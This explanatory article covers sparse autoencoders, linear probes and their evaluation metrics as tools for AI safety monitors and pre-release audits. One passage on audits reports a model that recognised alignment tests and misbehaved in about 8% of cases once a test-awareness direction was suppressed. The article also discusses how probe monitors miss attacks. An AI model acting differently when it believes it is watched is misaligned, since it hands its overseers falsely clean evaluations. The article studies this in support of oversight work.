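# When a cheaper interpretability tool is good enough for safety decisions

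## Sparse autoencoders, probes and the decisions they inform

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between input and output. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, this means studying the numbers the model computes to produce each word. Developers analyze those numbers with tools that range in size from a classifier of a few kilobytes to systems that contain whole copies of the model. The results help them decide whether to release a model, block a request or call in a human reviewer.

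Demand for readings of a model's internals has grown because a model's written output now reveals less about what the model is doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for that reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. It now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of misbehaviour and monitors that inspect a model's internals.

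### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called an activation. This list has 1,024 entries in Pythia-410M, one of the small open models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). An activation can carry a lot of information about the context, such as the likely occupation of the person typing, but the numbers are "opaque to a human reader" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

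Researchers first tried to read networks one neuron at a time, a neuron being a single unit that outputs a single number. This had some success, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. The name for this is polysemanticity. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a model has more concepts to keep track of than it has numbers to keep them in. It therefore gives each concept a direction, meaning a fixed pattern spread over many numbers, and lets the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token. (Not everyone accepts that neurons are a poor unit: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found them as sparse a basis as the learned directions described next.)

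### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, one could make activations readable by finding the directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to do this. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry is a latent, with a direction that stays fixed after training and a strength that varies from token to token. The number of latents is the dictionary width. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained SAEs with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000, and give the standard form in three equations:

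$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first equation is the encoder, which computes a strength for every latent from the activation $x$. It multiplies $x$ by the latent's row of weights in $W_E$, adds an offset from $b_E$, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The second equation is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's direction (a column of $W_D$) by its strength, then sums the results and adds a constant offset $b_D$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The third equation is the loss that training minimizes. It is the squared error between the activation and the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

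A toy case shows the parts working together. Take an activation of only four numbers, (3.1, 5.2, 2.0, 0.8), and a dictionary of twelve latents with no decoder offset. Suppose the encoder gives nine latents a strength of zero and the other three these values:

| Latent | Direction | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5 | (3.0, 4.0, 0, 0) |
| French | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0) |
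| Surname | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Reconstruction | | | (3.0, 5.2, 2.2, 0.8) |

The token might be a surname in a French court judgment. You couldn't tell this from the second number alone, because its value of 5.2 combines contributions from "legal text" and "French", which is a small example of polysemanticity.

The reconstruction is slightly off in the first and third places, so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The strengths sum to 8, so with $\lambda$ at 0.01 the loss is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. Silencing the surname latent would cut the penalty to 0.07 but raise the error to 0.81, for a loss of 0.88. With $\lambda$ at 1, the same change would lower the loss from 8.05 to 7.81, so training would push the SAE towards dropping the surname. A heavier penalty therefore gives a shorter description but loses detail. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey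 on Sparse Autoencoders* that with no penalty at all, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest latents on each token.

The training loss doesn't measure meaning, so a person or another language model writes labels like those in the table afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate a latent most strongly. Some labels fit well. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that activated mostly on apostrophes, and removing it made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. But the same dictionary split apostrophes among several latents, with separate ones for contractions like "they'll" and "don't". A latent can have a clear meaning and still cover only part of the concept someone had in mind. Researchers can score how faithful and how sparse an SAE is, and how well the descriptions fit its latents.

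### Linear probes

A linear probe is far simpler. It is a classifier that looks for one property, such as "this request seeks help with a cyberattack". For an activation $x$ it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of weights as long as the activation, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. To judge a whole prompt, the basic version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe averages $w \cdot x$ over all the tokens first. Someone must supply examples with labels, harmful and harmless, and training adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The operator then picks a cut-off, and anything that scores above it triggers an action.

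For activations of 1,024 numbers, the probe has 1,025 adjustable values, while an SAE with a dictionary of only 2,048 entries has more than two million. Just as importantly, training a probe requires labels, so somebody has to know what to look for beforehand. An SAE is trained without labels, and an investigator may find an entry in its dictionary that nobody thought to ask about.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend SAEs by arguing that their best-known failures come from tasks where the concept is given in advance, such as detecting it in text or steering a model towards it. They argue that the successes come from tasks where the goal is to find the concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call SAEs a powerful tool for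 unsupervised discovery but recommend building a dataset once it is clear what to study. Peng and colleagues also cite some recent gains for SAEs on known concepts, so the distinction is not absolute, but it is a good starting point for choosing a tool.

### Monitors and audits

A monitor checks a model's activity while people use it, looking for problems the developer has already named. It has to check a great deal of traffic, nearly all of it harmless. Google has deployed probes as monitors on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. An attacker may get help if the monitor misses a request. If it raises a false alarm, a programmer with a legitimate question may get a refusal, or a reviewer wastes time.

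When attacks are rare, even a monitor with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A monitor with 90% recall (the share of attacks it catches) and a 0.5% false positive rate (the share of harmless requests it flags) will catch 90 attacks and flag about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. Kramár and colleagues account for this when choosing a cut-off by giving the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. For harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a student's question about a famous breach, they give false alarms less weight than misses.

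An audit examines the model itself for hidden or dangerous tendencies, often before anyone has identified a specific problem. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Nanda and colleagues recount that Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and misbehaviour reappeared in roughly 8% of cases. If the team had missed this, Anthropic would have made its release decision with a falsely clean result, and users would have received a model whose behaviour outside tests had not been measured.

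A false alarm does much less harm in an audit. Investigators may spend days on a false lead, but they can check it by other means before anyone acts on it. Peng and colleagues make a related argument in favour of SAEs. They say an unreliable latent does limited damage because researchers can test a concept directly on the data once a search has found it. But checking leads cannot reveal a problem that the search missed. An auditor should therefore tolerate many more false leads per real finding than the operator of a monitor could, and should worry more about what a cheaper tool misses.

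### What it means for a cheaper tool to be good enough

A cheaper tool is good enough for a job if using it instead of a more expensive one, the reference tool, would not change too many safety decisions for the worse. A decision changes for the worse when the reference tool would have led to the right action and the cheaper tool leads to the wrong one. How many such changes are too many depends on how serious misses and false alarms are in that job, so the same tool may be good enough for monitoring but not for an audit.

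The definition refers to decisions because two tools can have similar scores but lead to different decisions. If the reference tool catches 90 of 100 real attacks and the cheaper tool catches 88, the cheaper tool may have missed only two attacks that the reference tool caught. Or it may have missed 12 that the reference tool caught and caught 10 that it missed. Recall is the same in both cases, but 22 decisions change in the second instead of two, and whether that is acceptable depends on which attacks are in each group. Even a very high score is not enough to judge a tool. One common score is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 1 is perfect. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, cites earlier work in which a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 did not necessarily identify malicious content.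 It also cites a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 that could lower success when it was allowed to intervene.

Measures of SAE quality are even further removed from any decision. Nanda and colleagues say that new SAE designs improved the standard reconstruction scores, but that it was unclear how much the improvement mattered. They ask "What error do we need" and how one could use the answer to learn what an SAE can do.

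An audit involves a few major decisions. A cheaper tool could miss half of the reference tool's findings without changing the verdict on release, if the other half were damning enough, but missing even one finding could also reverse the verdict.

### Two kinds of cost, and accuracy

A tool that is cheaper to build is often more expensive to run. Using a second language model to judge every request costs little to build, since someone only has to write a prompt, but Kramár and colleagues note that it could double the cost of the service if it is as capable as the model it watches. A probe costs more to build but less to run, because the monitored model already computes the activations the probe uses. They put its running cost at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier's. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports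 that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language-model monitors at about a millionth of the cost.

Building a probe can still be expensive, because it requires labelled data and some data are hard to train on. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on long inputs of up to a million tokens, the activations no longer fit in their accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much as on short inputs.

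Training and labelling an SAE takes a lot of resources, but one dictionary can serve many questions, whereas a probe needs new examples for each one. The compute needed to run an SAE depends on how much of it is used. With 2,048 latents and activations of 1,024 numbers, the full encoder needs about two million multiplications per token. Monitoring a single latent in the standard design takes only that latent's row of the encoder, or 1,024 multiplications, the same as a linear probe. This compute hardly matters for an auditor who goes through a few thousand transcripts once, but it can outweigh every other consideration for a monitor on a busy service.

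A method that takes more resources also isn't necessarily more accurate. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, where classifiers trained on an SAE's latents did not outperform classifiers trained on the raw activations. This is to be expected, because an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain more information than the activation does and usually contain less. In the toy example, the reconstruction was off by 0.1 in the first number and 0.2 in the third. If the property of interest lay in that error, a classifier trained on the raw activation could detect it, but one trained on the latents might not.

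Probes that take little compute have also outperformed language models. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, detected harmful prompts better than much larger language-model monitors, including GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. The comparison used one test set and models that are now old, and *Beyond Linear Probes* describes the result as initial evidence. Still, it is enough reason not to assume by default that the tool that takes more compute is more accurate. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate.

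## Measuring reconstruction, sparsity and recovered loss

Developers usually report three things about an SAE: how closely its reconstructions match the original activations, how many latents it uses on each token, and how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstructions replace the original activations. These are quick to compute because they don't need labelled examples or human judgement. Karvonen and colleagues took about nine minutes per SAE to run this set of measurements on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

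### Explained variance

To measure reconstruction, researchers run ordinary text through the language model, collect the activations at one layer and pass each of them through the SAE. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over tokens. In the toy example above, the squared error on the one token was 0.05. Whether that is large depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and between layers. Researchers therefore divide the error by the error they would get from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$, and subtract the result from one:

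$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

If an SAE's squared error averages 0.05 over a large sample, and the activations' squared distance from their mean averages 0.5, the explained variance is 90%. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the mean scores 0. Some papers instead report the unexplained share (10% in this example), under names such as normalised MSE. A high score doesn't guarantee that the SAE has learned the right latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found SAEs that explained about 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 7–9% of the features used to build it.

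The score can also be high for an uninteresting reason. Many language models produce a few enormous values, known as massive activations, in particular positions such as the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models and found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers. An SAE can reproduce that direction almost exactly and get most of the available credit for it. If $w$ is the direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share $U$ splits into two parts:

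$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

If $w$ is 0.999 and an SAE makes no error along the dominant direction, it can miss a third of the variance outside that direction and still leave only 0.03% of the total unexplained. Delisle and Tan got a very similar result when they trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

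Those SAEs were small and were trained on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, so the 33% is not a fair estimate for the best available SAEs. But the problem also affects Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs released by Google, where the unexplained share of the variance is about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as it is overall. Leaving out the first token helps in some models. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7%. Delisle and Tan got better results by removing the direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Anyone comparing two explained variances should at least check that they come from the same model, layer and tokens, and ask for the scores without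 the dominant direction.

### Sparsity and the trade-off curve

L0 is the average number of latents with a strength above zero:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert h \rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries in the list of strengths $h$. The toy token had three active latents, so its count was 3. Karvonen and colleagues average over 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens from a collection of web pages. They skip the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, because some SAEs never saw them in training.

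The developer chooses L0 directly in designs that keep only the K strongest latents on each token. The older design penalizes the latents' strengths instead, so L0 depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$, and the developer has to try several weights to get near a target.

An SAE that may use more latents can usually reconstruct more accurately, so neither reconstruction nor sparsity is informative alone. Suppose one SAE explains 85% of the variance with 100 active latents and another explains 80% with 40. The second might be the better design, and would perhaps reach 88% with 100. To compare designs, researchers train SAEs of each design at different sparsity levels and plot a curve of reconstruction against L0 for each design. One design is clearly better if its curve is higher at every L0.

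Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used such curves to show that their new design needed about half as many active latents as the older one for comparable reconstruction. They gave the older design a 50% wider dictionary because the new one took up to 50% more compute to train. Without this adjustment, the extra compute would have made the new design look even better.

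Comparing SAEs at a single L0 can give the wrong impression of whether design matters. Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences between designs below an L0 of 100. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences shrank, and only the original design and one variant still lagged behind. They recommend comparing SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200.

Dictionary width needs the same care, because a wider dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that activates one latent per token. It could have a separate latent for every possible activation, pointing in exactly the right direction. Its explained variance would be 100% and its L0 would be 1, the best possible combination, but it would be a lookup table. The label on a latent could only be something like "this word in this exact context", and an investigator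 would learn nothing from it about what that context has in common with any other.

Real SAEs are far from this limit. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fitted a formula to the errors of SAEs that they had trained on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. One term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The other depends only on the number of active latents $k$:

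$$\text{floor} = \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

This gives a floor of about 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.18 for 128, so if the trend continued, roughly a fifth of the variance would stay unexplained however wide the dictionary became. The fit describes only what their training method achieved at the sizes they tried, and a better method might have a lower floor. Still, it suggests that widening the same kind of dictionary has diminishing returns.

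### Loss recovered

Explained variance measures how closely the copy matches the original activation, while loss recovered measures how well the model still works when the copy replaces it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2.0}$, or 13.5%, for the right token.

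To test an SAE, researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers. They then compare three losses: the original model's loss ($H_{\text{orig}}$), the loss with the reconstruction ($H_{\text{SAE}}$), and the loss with the activation set to zero ($H_0$).

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

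In a hypothetical example, a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activation set to zero, and 2.2 with the SAE inserted. The score is (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 98%, even though the SAE raises the loss by 0.2 and lowers the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 11.1%. An SAE that raised the loss to 3.0 would still score 90%, but the typical probability would be only 5%.

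The scores are so high because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this baseline but call it "arguably too poor a baseline" and consider the mean activation a better choice. Using the mean keeps whatever is common to all tokens, so the loss rises less. If the loss with the mean activation were 7.0, the same SAE would score 96%.

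The comparison point also depends on which part of the model the SAE reads. Most SAEs read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Zeroing the stream erases everything computed so far, whereas zeroing the output of one component within a layer often does little harm. The table uses invented numbers to show how this changes the score when the SAE raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 in every case.

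| Comparison point | Loss at that point | Loss recovered | Raw loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream set to zero | 12.0 | 98% | 0.2 |
| Residual stream set to its mean | 7.0 | 96% | 0.2 |
| Output of one component set to zero | 2.5 | 60% | 0.2 |

The raw increase in loss shows that the third SAE did the same damage as the first, although the percentages alone make it look much worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the raw increase, and they switched to it in later work. They also point out that the choice doesn't affect how SAEs at the same place in the same model rank, because changing the comparison point only rescales the results. The percentage misleads mainly when someone compares SAEs at different places, or takes 98% to mean that 98% of the model's ability has survived.

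Some recent papers, such as *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), report both loss recovered and the raw increase in loss. That paper also reports the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole set of next-token probabilities has moved. KL divergence can detect changes that the loss misses. If the reconstruction leaves the correct token's probability unchanged but reshuffles the others, the loss stays the same and the KL divergence rises.

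### Lost loss as lost training compute

A raw increase in loss, such as 0.2, is hard to interpret on its own. Gao and colleagues proposed translating it into training compute. Developers know from training models of different sizes how loss falls as compute grows, so they can estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted.

Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and read GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual zero-based formula. But GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place had the same loss as a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

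Both figures can be right because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss in the invented example were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a loss of 2.2 instead of 2.0 would correspond to $(2.0/2.2)^{20}$, or about 15%, of the original compute. With an exponent of −0.1, it would be 39%. This conversion therefore requires a reliable curve relating loss to compute for the model family, which usually only the developer has.

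A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would still have been capable, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost nine-tenths of its abilities. The figure also doesn't show which abilities suffered, because a smaller model and a large model with an SAE inserted can have the same average loss but make mistakes on quite different texts.

### What an average can hide

For safety work, how the damage is distributed across tokens may matter more than its total. Suppose two SAEs each raise the average loss by 0.01, so both recover 99.9% in the invented example. The first raises it by 0.01 on every token, which lowers the probability of each right token by about 1% of its value, too little to notice. The second leaves the loss unchanged on 499 of every 500 tokens but raises it by 5 on the other, enough to cut the right token's probability from 50% to about 0.3%. If the damaged tokens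 come from discussions of nerve agents, the second SAE has lost the model's information about a subject an investigator would want to examine.

Explained variance has the same weakness, and the usual test data make it worse. Karvonen and colleagues compute loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of web text, about 410,000 tokens. That is enough for a stable average, but the text may contain hardly any dangerous content. A developer who wants to know whether an SAE preserves such content has to collect a sample of it and compute the scores on that sample separately.

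Averages have hidden failures in practice too. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* (2025), a report from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, examined a circuit, a small part of a model that is supposed to account for how it does one task. The task was to choose the right verb form in sentences like "The girls that the assistants hate go". The score was the share of the model's performance that survived when everything outside the circuit was replaced by its average, and its mean across sentences was 0.83. But the score divides by how strongly the full model prefers the right verb, so it became extremely large on sentences where that preference was close to zero. When the project kept only the sentences where the model was confident, about a third of the total, the mean fell to 0.53. Almost no individual sentence scored close to that mean, because the circuit worked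 on roughly half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

Two reconstructions can also lose different information from the same text. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) considers everything that a linear model, such as a probe, could compute from an activation. It proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equal L0 while each preserves a signal that the other damages. The proof uses a two-dimensional example in which each reconstruction gets a different coordinate wrong by the same amount.

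The difference also shows up in a real model. Deshpande trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and gave one of each pair an extra training term for preserving such signals. Over three pairs, the extra term reduced the damage to these signals by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing reconstruction error. This too was an average, and in every group of tokens tested some signals came out worse. So a developer whose monitor runs a probe on an SAE's reconstructions can't infer from high explained variance that the probe will still work, and has to test it.

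### Errors with a pattern

Squared error gives every direction equal weight, but the later layers of a model respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Two SAEs with the same squared error can therefore increase the model's loss by different amounts. The two measures often move together. Gao and colleagues found a smooth relationship between squared error and the increase in loss when they held L0 fixed and changed only the width. The relationship did not hold in other cases, such as when they changed the number of active latents after training. *ReSAE* (2026) describes a design that explains less variance than standard SAEs but recovers the loss better when reconstructions replace the activations at several layers at once.

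In early 2024, the researcher Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological because they seemed to lie in the directions that would disrupt the predictions most.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced Gurnee's result but objected to the comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, while Gurnee's random points could lie in any direction. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved activations along the difference between two other real activations. This generally affected predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did, although the effect varied considerably between layers. By this standard,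 SAE errors were not unusually harmful. They were still far more harmful than random noise of the same size, so squared error alone is a poor guide to how much an SAE disturbs the model.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether linear formulas could predict an SAE's errors from the original activation, using released SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In most layers, the formulas accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error. They also predicted 15% to 72% of the error itself, including its direction. Random errors would not have been predictable, so the SAEs consistently failed to learn some directions in the activations. These errors matter because, in the verb experiment, removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs from the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

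Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear formula could predict stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. These results are from 2024 and concern models that are now old, but they suggest a check that takes little compute: before training a wider SAE, run the narrow one on the content that matters and see where its errors are largest. If it does unusually badly on, say, conversations about weapons, a wider one of the same kind will probably have its largest errors there too.

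## Measuring whether the latents have a clear meaning

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately with latents nobody can interpret, so researchers separately score how clear the latents' meanings are. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguishes specificity from sensitivity. Specificity is the chance that a concept is present when the latent is active, which statisticians usually call precision. Sensitivity, or recall, is the chance that the latent is active when the concept is present.

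The difference between precision and recall matters a great deal for a latent that serves as an alarm. If a latent labelled "requests for malware" has low precision, the operator will soon notice the false alarms. If it has low recall, nothing alerts the operator to the attacks it misses. The most common score of meaning mainly measures precision, so a latent can score well and still miss attacks.

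### Automated interpretability

Many SAEs have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label by hand. The usual solution is to have a language model describe each latent and then test whether the description lets a judge, also a language model, predict when the latent is active. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the version that Karvonen and colleagues use in SAEBench:

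1. Run about two million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, and cut out short passages of 21 tokens.
2. For one latent, collect the 12 passages where it is most active, 7 more where it is active to varying degrees, and 10 random ones.
3. Show a language model 10 of the strongest passages and 5 of the varied ones, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
4. Shuffle the other 14 passages (two of the strongest, two varied and ten random), remove the markings, and ask the judge which of them activate the latent, given only the description.
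5. Record the share of correct answers, repeat for 1,000 latents and take the mean.

The scores are high because most test passages are random, and most latents are inactive on most text. A judge that always answered "inactive" would get about 10 out of 14 right, or 71%. A judge using a description that fitted only the two strongest passages would get 12 out of 14 right, or 86%, despite missing half of the active passages.

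In the original version of this test, called simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compares simulation with two cheaper methods. In detection, which SAEBench's test resembles, the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents cost an estimated $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

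Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method, because each misses some errors. If a latent is active on "charge" only in criminal cases and the description reads "the word charge", the judge can do well at fuzzing, but in detection it would wrongly pick passages about batteries. They also found that descriptions written only from the passages where a latent was most active were specific but often failed to cover weaker activity. A test that used only such passages would not have revealed this.

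Automated interpretability is most relevant to audits, because an investigator who looks up the active latents on a suspicious transcript needs their labels to be right. The score is much less informative for a monitor. Four of the 14 test passages come from places where the latent was active and the other ten are random, so a passage that contains the concept but doesn't activate the latent can appear only by chance.

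### Agreement with human raters

The judge is a substitute for a person, so several groups have checked whether people give similar scores. Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Some of the disagreement may arise because the people rated how well a description fitted, while the judge made predictions.

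*C²R* (2026) describes a study in which people did the same task as the language model. Three annotators worked on 30 latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and made 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as the humans 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and automated scores was only 0.74. If a latent is inactive on most passages, as in SAEBench, two raters who usually answer "inactive" will usually agree, so high agreement on single answers is easy to reach.

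*RouterInterp* (2026) also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. On both measures, people agreed with the automated judge about as well as they agreed with each other. However, the study was small, and the descriptions covered routing (which part of a model processes which tokens) rather than SAE latents.

A latent with a clear meaning can still get a bad score if its description is poor. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided this problem by not using descriptions. They showed the rater five passages, four that activated a latent and one that didn't, and asked which was the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose did the human ratings themselves, on 56 latents from SAEs for a very small model, SmolLM2 135M. They picked the odd passage 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the latents scored above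 80%, and one in seven below 30%.

These human scores correlated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 0.84. On a separate set of 40 latents, the two human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude's correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69, though each latent had only three to five trials. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker judge, did much worse, finding the intruder only 27% of the time, so a developer who chooses a cheaper judge may conclude that readable latents are meaningless.

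On this evidence, a capable judge ranks latents roughly as people do, but the samples are small and the models are far smaller than those developers deploy. A developer who plans to rely on ten particular latents could have people check all ten.

### Why a plain average misleads

Developers usually summarize an SAE by its mean score over a random sample of latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that this average can hide serious problems. They imagined an SAE in which most latents each detect a specific pair of neighbouring words, while a few latents with no clear meaning do all the reconstruction of the activation. The table gives invented numbers for such an SAE.

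| | Tidy latents | Unreadable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the dictionary | 9,900 | 100 |
| Share of tokens on which each is active | 0.001% | 50% |
| Interpretability score | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Average number active on a token | 0.1 | 50 |

The plain mean is 0.946, which looks excellent. But anyone who looked at a typical token would see about 50 active latents and be unable to read any of them. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a mean that weights each latent by how often it is active:

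$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of latent $i$ and $f_i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active. These shares sum to L0. The weighted score in the example is 0.551.

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The plain means showed no clear pattern, but the weighted means showed that interpretability fell as L0 rose for nearly all the SAEs. They also found that latents that were active more often tended to be less interpretable.

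The weighted score is the better guide for an auditor who wants to know how much of an ordinary transcript will be readable, but it barely reflects whether the latents for rare dangers are readable. If all 9,900 readable latents in the example became as unreadable as the other 100, the weighted score would fall by less than 0.001, even if one of those 9,900 was the only latent for nerve agents. A developer who cares about particular dangers has to score the relevant latents individually.

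Even labeling a latent may be hard for rare concepts, because there are hardly any examples to work from. When Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens through SAEs of a similar width, also for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the latents were never active. The share was lower with longer passages and with text closer to the training data.

### Whether a latent is active every time

In 2024, Anthropic tested some of the latents it had used to showcase an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. A newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated how relevant 160,000 snippets of text were to each latent's concept. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive on most of the snippets where their concept was present, including highly relevant ones. For example, the brain science latent was inactive throughout a passage about the molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing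 through scar tissue. Anthropic found other latents that were active on text where the showcased ones were not, so the SAE seemed to spread each topic over several latents.

The gaps can be hard to predict from a latent's label. In a later update, Anthropic mentioned that a "flower" latent might activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) automated a test of whether a latent activates on new text similar to the text that already activates it. For each latent, the researchers collected 15 passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity was the share of new passages that activated it. They tested a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of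 the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

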